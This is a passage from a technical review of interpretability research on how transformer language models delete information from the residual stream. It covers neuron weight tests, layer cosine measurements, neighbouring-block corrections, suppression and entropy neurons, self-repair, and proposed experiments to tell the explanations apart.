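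Several researchers argued in 2026 that neurons are much easier to understand than this suggests. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

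Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Both can be right about the limits of current understanding even if most neurons have one main job, because knowing each neuron's job doesn't explain how millions of them work together.

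Experiments provide firmer support for parts of Cammarata's view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single function or one that far outweighs the others, though some have several unrelated functions.

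Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds *John* in both of these seemingly unrelated cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The *John* neuron adds *John* by subtracting its output weight, which is another reason not to infer what a gated neuron does from the direction of its output weight alone.

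Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This matters for deletion because a late neuron can cancel an early output by writing its negative only if the stream still represents that information in the same direction. Oskin, however, found that a vector added before the second block keeps only about a tenth of its direction. The two results are compatible if each direction keeps its meaning while the intervening layers move particular pieces of information from one direction to another.

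The new evidence is strongest for neurons that are rarely active, but the neurons with the most opposed weights in GPT-2 are active most of the time. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on later components when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and that descriptions of them are also most accurate then. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons that recur across training runs are rarely active but respond strongly when they are. The other neurons' activations usually follow a bell curve, with no separate group of strong responses to interpret.

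It may be better to study neurons of this second kind as a group than individually, since a group can divide up the same deletion in many ways. Each neuron's contribution to the stream is still exact, so one can measure deletion without first interpreting any neuron, by adding up the whole layer's outputs and comparing the sum with what the stream already contains.

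## Where in the network deletion happens, and whether deeper models do more of it

The idea that deep models have many deleting neurons can mean that late blocks contain more of them than early blocks of the same model, or that models with many blocks contain more of them than models with few. Several studies have measured how deletion varies across blocks within a model, but their results seem to conflict. There is much less evidence about how it varies between models of different depths.

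### Comparing a block's output with the stream

For each block of Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the sum of the attention and MLP outputs and the residual stream entering the block. If features are orthogonal, a negative cosine means the block erases some of what is there, a cosine of zero means it writes something new, and a positive cosine means it strengthens existing content.

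The cosine was near zero at the very start of the network, then mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it switched abruptly to positive, at about the depth where the blocks' outputs become small relative to the stream. The other Llama and Qwen models tested had a similar pattern. By this measure, net deletion happens mainly in the first half of the network, although the stream has collected far more outputs by the second half.

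How much a block erases depends on the size of the cosine and the length of the block's output, not just on the cosine's sign. The change along the stream's own direction, as a share of the stream's length, is the cosine times the ratio of the output's length to the stream's. For example, a block with a cosine of −0.3 and an output a third as long as the stream removes 10%. In the second half of the network, outputs are short relative to the stream, so even a clearly positive cosine adds little.

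Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that updates to the stream in Llama 3.1 8B grow in length fastest in the last third of the network, while successive stream vectors become more alike. A longer update can change the stream's direction less if the stream is also longer, or if the update points along it.

Csordás and colleagues give two caveats. First, if features overlap in superposition, a block can write a new feature that points slightly against the stream, making the cosine negative even though any erasure is incidental. Second, a block may erase and write at the same time, and the cosine does not show the new features. If the stream is a single feature of length 1, and a block removes it completely while writing new content of length 10 at right angles to it, the cosine is only −0.1.

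### What happens when a block is missing

In a different test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a block, so the stream passed through unaltered, and recorded the largest relative change in each later block's output over all positions and several prompts. Skipping a block in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later blocks' outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but it affected the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping an early block did.

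They then skipped blocks only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping blocks in the second half of the network made almost no difference, apart from a few at the very top. They also applied the unembedding to the stream at every depth, a method called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the cosine turns positive.

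Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction. Positive cosines in the second half fit this, since raising the score of the token already ranked highest strengthens what is in the stream. In Qwen 3 32B, the early blocks seem to work independently of each other, and the model combines information from earlier positions only from about block 40 onward, yet its cosines follow the usual pattern. The sign of the cosine and the way blocks depend on each other are therefore separate properties.

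### The switch in Qwen2.5

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated these measurements on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the cosines for whole blocks, attention layers and MLP layers, and recorded where the average turns from negative to positive. They call this point the effective depth, on the view that later blocks only refine. For each size, they tested a base model, an instruction-tuned one and one trained to write long chains of reasoning, on three tasks ranging from everyday language understanding to competition mathematics. That makes nine measurements per size:

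| Parameters | Blocks | Average switch point, as a share of depth | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.64 | 0.61–0.75 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.62 | 0.43–0.75 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.63 | 0.56–0.69 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 |

The switch usually happens closer to two thirds of the way through the network in Hu and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as near the middle. They call the fraction stable across sizes, which is roughly right, but the deepest model switches somewhat later than the others. The comparison covers only three depths, because two of the four sizes have the same number of blocks. Two alternative definitions, based on the logit lens, put the effective depth at 75–97% of the network, apart from one outlier of 7%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable.

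Neither harder tasks nor training on long reasoning moved the switch consistently. Csordás and colleagues also found that Llama and Qwen models don't use more of their depth for harder questions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), however, reports that among GPT-2 and Pythia models finetuned on a relational reasoning task, those finetuned with the fewest constraints used more layers to integrate information when the task was harder. This result doesn't concern deletion, but it suggests that how early and late blocks divide the work depends partly on training.

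### Blocks that reverse the block before them

A negative cosine between a block's output and the whole stream doesn't show which earlier block's output is being erased. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of every pair of blocks on about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring blocks tended to point in opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. The outputs of blocks further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively aligned.

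This may explain much of the erasing phase. Let $c_l$ be the output of block $l$ and $x$ the stream that enters it, which is the embedding $e$ plus all earlier blocks' outputs. Then

$$x \cdot c_l = e \cdot c_l + \sum_{i<l} c_i \cdot c_l .$$

If the terms for older blocks are zero or positive on average, a negative total must come from the embedding or the block immediately before. Suppose the previous block's output is 30% as long as the stream and orthogonal to the rest of it. If the current block's output has a cosine of −0.2 with that output and zero with everything else, its cosine with the whole stream is −0.06. So the first half of Llama could appear to erase information generally even if each block mainly revises the previous block's output. This is only an inference, because the two studies used different texts and mostly different model sizes, and an average cosine ignores vector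 length.

The opposition between neighbouring blocks in Llama 3.1 8B depends on the particular token, rather than on each block always writing in its own fixed direction. When Patrawala and colleagues compared the output of one block at one token with the output of the next block at a different token, the cosines averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033.

To test whether the second block responds to the first, they also varied the amount of the first block's output in the second block's input, from none to double the normal amount. The second block wrote against this output more strongly as the amount increased, in a nearly linear relationship. With the first block's output removed, the cosine became positive in some cases, meaning that the second block supplied part of what was missing.

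The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues computed how the second block's output responds to small changes in its input and split this response into separate directions, each with a value. A value of −1 means the block exactly cancels any addition to the stream in that direction. Among the 50 directions that contributed most to the first block's output, the values clustered around −1 and +0.5 for pairs of blocks with a clear correction, so the second block fully cancelled some directions and strengthened others. For other pairs, the values clustered around zero. But these 50 directions contain only a little over 15% of the variation in the first block's output, so the clusters don't show what happens to most of it.

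Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one block writes several interpretations to the residual stream and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the number 1,808,202, for example, one block might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" for the token "202", and the next might delete the wrong ones. They did not test this directly, but corrections depend on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, numbers, dates and punctuation marks had more than 11 corrections per token on average, while words such as "sustainability" had fewer than 8. Each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text added about one correction.

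The marker that opens every text had no erasure. An output would be easiest to cancel there, but no context could make one interpretation better than another. In this account, most of the erasure would be conditional deletion, and only one block could use the rejected content before it disappears.

The corrections develop during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of them after 5% of training, but they had appeared in the middle of the network by 21% and continued to strengthen. They also occur in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise the layers' outputs, so they are probably not just a response to the difficulty of predicting the stream's scale.

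GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't have them. Patrawala and colleagues suspect the reason is dropout, which these architectures apply to layer outputs, randomly setting some values to zero during training. That is plausible, since a block can't rely on cancelling an output that may be partly missing. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that GPT-2's early blocks contain frequently active neurons that write against what they read. If those neurons delete anything, they must either have too small an effect to show up in the average output of a whole block or delete something other than the previous block's output.

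### Why the neurons' weights suggest the opposite

The neuron weights in newer models suggest the reverse order, with enrichment in the early-middle blocks and depletion near the end. Both kinds of study include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so a difference between models doesn't explain the disagreement.

The weight test compares what each neuron reads with what it writes, and counts every neuron equally, however often it is active. The layer test runs the model on real text and compares everything in the stream with the combined output of all active neurons, usually including the output of the attention heads. A neuron can therefore write against the stream as a whole without writing against the direction it reads.

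A neuron can count as enrichment by its weights while its block counts as erasing by the layer test. Suppose an early block, without normalisation, receives the stream (3, 4, 0), where the first entry stands for "million" and the second for "thousand". The block has a single ReLU neuron with input weight (1, 0, 0) and output weight (0.6, −0.8, 0). The neuron reads 3 and adds (1.8, −2.4, 0), which strengthens "million" and removes more than half of "thousand". Its input and output weights have a cosine of 0.6, which makes it an enrichment neuron, but its output has a cosine of −0.28 with the stream, so the layer test counts the block as erasing.

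In a late block, let the stream be (3, 4, 1). The first entry is now evidence from the context, the second a prediction of "Paris" and the third a weaker prediction of "London". One neuron reads the third entry and subtracts it, with weights (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Another reads the first entry and adds to the second, with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Together they add (0, 3, −1):

| | Early block | Late block |
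|---|---|---|
| Stream before | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 1) |
| Cosines between input and output weights | 0.6 | −1 and 0 |
| Layer's output | (1.8, −2.4, 0) | (0, 3, −1) |
| Cosine of output with stream | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| Stream after | (4.8, 1.6, 0) | (3, 7, 0) |

The late block completely deletes "London" and contains no enrichment neurons. The layer test still classifies the block as strengthening the stream, because "Paris" makes up much more of the stream than "London" does.

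The same thing can happen in real blocks, which have thousands of neurons. Patrawala and colleagues found that MLP layers do most of the correcting, writing against the output of both the preceding attention and MLP layers. They do so in the blocks where the weights mostly suggest enrichment. Near the end of the network, a small group of depletion neurons can remove particular predictions while the rest of the layer reinforces the leading one. Neither test is enough to locate deletion on its own, because the layer test misses small deletions and the weight test misses neurons that read one thing and remove another.

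### A late sharpening stage

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, offer a broader account of how computation changes with depth. They removed single blocks or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models still made the same top prediction 72–95% of the time, with the worst damage coming from changes to the first and last blocks. From this and other measurements, including some on Phi, Llama and Qwen models, they propose four overlapping stages:

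1. **Detokenization.** The first blocks combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds up features of the text's meaning but makes little progress towards a prediction.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle, many neurons together turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The last blocks remove features that are no longer needed and narrow the prediction down.

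The evidence for sharpening mainly concerns tokens' scores (logits), although sharpening sounds much like memory management. Lad and colleagues counted prediction neurons, whose output weights strongly raise the logits of a particular set of tokens, and suppression neurons, whose output weights strongly lower them. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the network, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. They also found that running a group of late blocks twice made the models' predictions more confident.

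A suppression neuron deletes something only if an earlier component raised the score it lowers. Lad and colleagues counted these neurons from their output weights, which don't show what was already in the stream.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons carry out the sharpening stage, but their own classification of OLMo-7B gives this little support. Only one of the model's 410 suppression neurons belongs to a depletion class. Another 206 are proportional change neurons, which can remove what their gates detect, and the remaining 203 write in a direction unrelated to what they read. Of the 847 plain depletion neurons, 187 are prediction neurons and none are suppression neurons.

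These labels are uncertain because a gated neuron can either add or subtract its output weight. Gerstner and Schütze used the angle between the gate and linear input weights to guess which a neuron typically does, but their *again* neuron often does the opposite of their guess. Still, the neurons that lower tokens' scores seem to be largely distinct from those that write against what they read.

### Models with more blocks

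If deletion becomes more necessary as outputs accumulate, models with more blocks should contain more deleting neurons, at least relative to their size. Gerstner and Schütze have the most suitable data, covering 12 models with 16 to 42 blocks. Their appendix plots the neuron classes block by block for every model, but they don't total each class across blocks or compare the totals with the number of blocks.

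The reported figures for the two OLMo models show why a few examples can't settle whether deeper models delete more. OLMo-7B has 32 blocks, and 3.5% of its neurons are conditional depletion neurons. OLMo-1B has 16 blocks, one of which contains 1,418 such neurons. If its other 15 blocks averaged 215 each, the two models would have the same share, and if they averaged more, OLMo-1B would have the larger share.

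Depth is also an imperfect measure of how crowded the stream is. OLMo-7B has twice as many blocks as OLMo-1B, but its stream is also wider, so the supposed pressure on the stream is only about a third higher. By the 2021 count, OLMo-1B has about 32 neurons per stream dimension before its midpoint, and OLMo-7B has about 43.

Lad and colleagues studied models with 12 to 48 blocks, but the suppression neurons they identified are at best an indirect measure of deletion. The differences between model families are also much larger than any obvious effect of depth. Suppression neurons make up nearly 25% of some layers in the best Phi models, which have no more than 32 blocks. Lad and colleagues put the density of prediction and suppression neurons in these models at 5 to 8 times that of GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 blocks.

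In Qwen2.5, the switch point comes at an average of 0.63 of the depth in the 28-block models, or after about 18 blocks, and at 0.70 in the 64-block model, or after about 45. Deeper models therefore probably have more blocks that erase on balance, even if the share of such blocks hardly changes. But the switch point marks only where the erasing phase ends, and each block in a deep model may erase less.

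Csordás and colleagues found some evidence that deeper models take smaller steps. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of the 48-block Qwen2.5 14B from that of the 28-block Qwen2.5 1.5B. The predictions worked best between blocks at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more blocks. If this holds beyond the one pair of models they compared, a deeper model could have more deleting neurons in total without deleting more information.

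*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also links the way loss falls with depth to layers that make similar, incremental updates. The influence of late layers doesn't always weaken as models grow. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the layer-skipping test on models trained on protein sequences and found that late layers had little effect on subsequent ones in both ProGen2 and ProGen3. The effect was even weaker in larger versions of ProGen2, but not in larger versions of ProGen3.

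None of these studies compares the number of deleting neurons across models of different depths, so the claim that deeper models have more of them is untested. A first count would be easy, because the neurons' weights are public for many models and the cosines are quick to compute. A proper test would require training several models on the same data, with the same stream width but different numbers of blocks, and then measuring how long each output lasts in the stream, as Janiak and colleagues did for one attention head. This measurement is needed because much of the deletion can't be detected from the weights alone.

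## Whether shortage of room explains the deletion

A count of deleting neurons in shallow and deep models would not reveal why they delete anything. Elhage and colleagues suggest the crowded stream as a reason in one sentence and don't spell out the argument. In full, it has six steps:

1. Room in the residual stream is scarce.
2. What a component writes stays in the stream after other components have used it.
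3. These leftovers make later components less accurate.
4. Deleting leftovers costs the model less than tolerating them.
5. Training therefore produces components that delete them.
6. Every added layer leaves more behind, so deeper models contain more such components.

There is modest evidence that the residual stream is short of room, since language models have slightly lower loss when the stream is wider. The architecture keeps a vector in the sum until something cancels it, but it is less certain that later components can still use that vector.

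*TIDE* (2026) describes a language model that adds a vector for the current token's identity to the stream at every block. Leaving this vector out at the first block raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) at least elevenfold on every dataset, while leaving it out at the second raised perplexity by 8–13%. The vector made little difference for several blocks after that, but it mattered again at intervals further on. *TIDE* interprets this as token identity surviving for several blocks until the computation uses it up. Later layers might have deleted the signal, moved it to other directions or masked it with other signals. In any of these cases, a transformer that doesn't add the vector again at later blocks could perform worse if it cleared a token's identity too early.

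### What leftovers cost

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) measured how much irrelevant content harms the performance of a very small model. A single attention head had to pass on which of 16 relevant features were present, while some of the items it read contained irrelevant features. The head worked in 64 dimensions, and the number of possible features ranged from 64 to 512. The keys contained only tags, so the head couldn't use an item's content to decide where to attend. Its error grew rapidly with the number of features per dimension.

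A norm gate, which filtered what the head read, brought the head's error close to that of a head trained with all irrelevant content removed. The gate lost its advantage when attention could depend on the content. Leftover content can therefore raise error substantially if the space is crowded and a head cannot avoid reading it.

A result from sorting suggests that information left in the stream after it has been read can have almost no effect on a model's predictions. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two blocks and one head per block to sort 16 or 32 numbers in ascending order. In 17 of the models that needed both attention layers, they let the first MLP layer read the first attention layer's output and then removed that output from the stream. The models still made the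 same prediction at least 98.5% of the time, and 99.9% on average.

The attention output was useless after a single MLP layer had read it, but leaving it in the stream changed hardly any answers, so these models did not need a neuron to delete it. However, the experiment couldn't have detected much benefit from deletion, because the models already sorted almost perfectly, and Gatmiry and colleagues compared only the top predictions. The residual stream is also much less crowded in a model with two blocks than in one with fifty.

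Removing the first MLP layer's output just before the unembedding left at least 91% of predictions unchanged in 12 of the 17 models, but only 2–47% in the other five. All five had to sort numbers from the larger ranges tested, up to 512 or 1,024. Whether the first layer's output is still needed for the final answer at that point therefore varies between models.

### Whether deletion is worth a neuron

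Suppose again that 100 equally strong features are active in random directions. Deleting one lowers the variance of the interference by 1% and the typical reading error by only 0.5%. If that feature is present at one token in a thousand, a neuron that deletes it provides this small benefit only at those tokens, so the neuron could probably do something more useful.

Deleting a strong feature helps more. If one of the 100 features is ten times as strong as the others, it accounts for about half of the variance, and deleting it lowers the error by 29%. Imprecise deletion also works. A neuron that misjudges the stream's scale and leaves 17% of a feature still removes 97% of that feature's interference, because variance depends on the square of what is left.

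If shortage of room drives deletion, the components that delete should target content that is strong, common and no longer needed. The attention head in GELU-4L whose output six later heads erase partly fits this description, because it writes mainly positional information, which is relevant to every token. The frequently active early neurons of GPT-2 could also fit, but a neuron that removes a rare word from the prediction does not.

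Even for strong content, a model has alternatives to deletion. Later heads can read directions that avoid an old output, activation functions can filter out weak interference, and later layers can write larger vectors. Nobody seems to have compared the drawbacks of these methods in a trained language model.

### Why more layers need not mean more deletion

Suppose each block writes $n$ features, and each feature is useful for the next $L$ blocks and then deleted. In a model with $D$ blocks, features from the last $L$ blocks never become leftovers. The model needs $n(D-L)$ deletions in total, or

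$$n\left(1 - \frac{L}{D}\right)$$

per block. With $L = 10$, a model with 12 blocks needs $0.17n$ deletions per block, one with 24 needs $0.58n$, one with 48 needs $0.79n$ and one with 96 needs $0.90n$. The total keeps growing with depth, but the share of each block's work that goes into deletion levels off.

This assumes that a feature's useful life, counted in blocks, is the same in all models. If a deeper model spreads the same computation over more blocks, as the comparison of two Qwen2.5 models suggested, $L$ grows in proportion to $D$ and the share doesn't change. Each block may also write fewer features, so the total may not grow.

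For the reversals that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring blocks, $L = 1$, and the share is 97% with 32 blocks and 98% with 64, so depth hardly matters. They also point out that such quick reversal is a strange way to free room, because a model could let several blocks use the information before erasing it, whereas here only one can. The information that the second block removes has had no time to accumulate, so a buildup of leftover information can't be the reason for the deletion.

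### Correcting the model's confidence

Near the end of the network, subtraction can improve a prediction directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that late suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, neurons that make years less likely tend to be active just before a year.

This makes sense if suppression neurons correct overconfidence. Suppose earlier neurons have raised the probability that the next token is a year to 90%, when the context justifies only 60%. Subtracting 1.8 from the logits of all years would lower it to 60%. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many prediction and suppression neurons, each with its own errors, together give a better estimate than any one of them could. They found the same late shift towards suppression in GPT-2 medium models trained from five different starting points and in Pythia models with up to 6.9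 billion parameters.

An attention head in GPT-2 small provides more detailed evidence. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues restricted the head's direct contribution to the logits to this behaviour, which they call copy suppression. The restricted version preserved 76.9% of the contribution's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

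The head reads what earlier components wrote and subtracts some of it, as a head that manages memory would. But if its main purpose were to free room, most of its benefit would have to come through later components that could then read the stream more accurately. McDougall and colleagues measured the routes separately and found that most of the head's effect on the loss comes from its direct contribution to the logits. Part of the rest passes through head 11.10, which also suppresses copying.

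Head 10.7's direct contribution makes the model less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more overconfident. McDougall and colleagues leave open why heads like 10.7 form. These heads may curb overconfidence in general or correct early heads that copy too readily. In GPT-2, they may also counteract a tendency to repeat the current token, which comes from using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models have separate matrices and still show a weaker form of copy suppression.

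Entropy neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues also studied, change the model's confidence without favouring particular tokens. They write large vectors in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. This increases the stream's scale, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits. If one token's logit is 3 above another's, it is 20 times as likely. Increasing the scale by half reduces the difference to 2 and the ratio to 7.4, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

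In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) confirmed this mechanism by fixing each neuron's activation at its average, with and without letting the normalisation scale respond. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

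One of them, neuron 11.2378, is especially active when a passage repeats and the model can predict the next token confidently. Limiting its activation during the repeat lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

The directions these neurons use make up only about a dozen of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. But even a few dimensions that barely affect the output are notable in a supposedly crowded stream. Earlier layers may still use them for other purposes.

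Adjusting the scale can also involve real deletion. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 medium whose output is nearly opposite to an entropy neuron's, with a cosine similarity of −0.89. Increasing this neuron's activation lowered the scale and made the model more confident. The neuron can lower the scale only by cancelling something already in the stream. The cancellation frees part of a direction, but the useful effect is the change in confidence.

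### Self-repair

When researchers disable part of a transformer, later parts often make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the answer's score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

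McGrath and colleagues describe the late MLP layers as possibly performing "an erasure/memory-management role". The experiment supports erasure, since the layers subtract less when there is less to subtract. It is weaker evidence for memory management, because the layers reduce the score of the model's top answer, which the unembedding is about to use, rather than information the model no longer needs.

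*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of erasure that looks like repair. If a head adds $x$ to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This kind of repair results from erasure, so it doesn't explain why the model erases anything.

Partial erasure could still be useful because it reduces the effect of errors. In the same example, an error of 1 in the head's output changes the final logit by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can cope with damage. Their model trained without ordinary dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for this behaviour.

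Rushing and Nanda are more sceptical that self-repair has a purpose. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, because removing a head usually shortens the final stream, and normalisation then enlarges everything else. This is a side effect of the intervention, and some of the remaining repair may be too, since a model never has to work with a missing head in normal use.

They also traced the repair to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron in the last MLP layer often made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect. Many of these neurons erased the head's output in the intact model, but different neurons did so on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A neuron dedicated to clearing that head's output after use should have ranked in the top ten much more often.

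### Removing noise instead of old information

Networks that compute with overlapping features need to prevent small errors from building up. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of this kind of error correction in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated a residual stream vector early in the network towards a direction associated with a concept, such as gender or wealth, and measured how much the stream changed near the end. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect became large beyond a certain angle.

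They then rotated towards mixtures of two concept directions. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which the effect becomes large for each direction alone, and let $\varphi$ determine the mixture. The angle $\alpha$ for the mixture fitted

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

If no direction is special, $p$ is 2. For concept directions, $p$ averaged about 2.3, so an even mixture of two equally sensitive concept directions has to be about 5% larger than either one alone to have the same effect. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six models, while random directions and principal components gave values close to 2.

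Later layers therefore seem to suppress a disturbance more when it doesn't line up with a feature. The experiment doesn't show that any neuron subtracts the disturbance, though, because layers that don't respond to small inputs would give a similar result.

Error correction, like memory management, depends on the stream being narrow, since features interfere only because they share dimensions. But it removes interference that was never useful, whereas memory management clears information that was useful earlier.

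### Telling the explanations apart

Three experiments could separate these explanations. One widens the stream while keeping the layers and the amount of computation the same. Another switches off the deleting components. The third tracks what later layers write in a direction after its old content has gone. The explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Reason for deletion | Wider stream | Deleting components switched off | Erased direction later on |
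|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing room | Less deletion | Later layers read other features less accurately | Unrelated new content appears |
| Correcting token scores | Little change | Overconfident predictions, mainly through direct effects on logits | No reuse needed |
| Adjusting the scale | Little change | Confidence changes, but the order of tokens hardly does | Remains available for adjusting the scale |
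| Stabilising against damage | Little change | Faults elsewhere do more harm | Part of the old content remains |
| Removing interference | Less deletion | Small errors grow from layer to layer | The feature stored there becomes easier to read |
| Rejecting wrong interpretations | Little change | More errors on ambiguous tokens | The same content survives where the context supports it |

Neurons might delete information to free room or to remove interference. Both explanations predict less deletion in a wider stream, so the widening experiment can't distinguish them, but tracking what components write in the erased direction could. Finding new content there would not be enough to show that the deletion freed room, because components write in overlapping directions all the time. The new content would have to become more common or easier to read after the deletion, and less so when the deletion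 is blocked.

Researchers have come closest to running the second experiment. The results for head 10.7 and the entropy neurons favour the view that these components affect the prediction directly over the view that they free room. But they are in the last two blocks of GPT-2 small, where few later layers could use any freed room. The early neurons with opposed input and output weights are better candidates for memory management, and nobody seems to have switched them off to test whether they free room for later layers.

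Published experiments that widen the stream mostly report loss and benchmark scores, not how much the models delete. *Deep Delta Learning* comes close to the design needed to test this explanation. Zhang and colleagues build in erasure, let the stream hold several values per feature, and compress it to the usual width before each layer. One could train narrow and wide versions, each with and without the erasing term. If erasure mainly frees room, removing the term should do less harm in the wide version.

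A wider model might delete less because it has learned a different method, rather than because it has more room. Gatmiry and colleagues varied the width of their sorting models from 32 to 80. At a width of 32, every model that learned the task relied on both attention layers, and at 80 none did. They widened the layers along with the stream, so the experiment didn't test storage alone, but it shows that width can affect which algorithm a model learns. An experiment on deletion would therefore have to check that the narrow and wide models perform the same computation.
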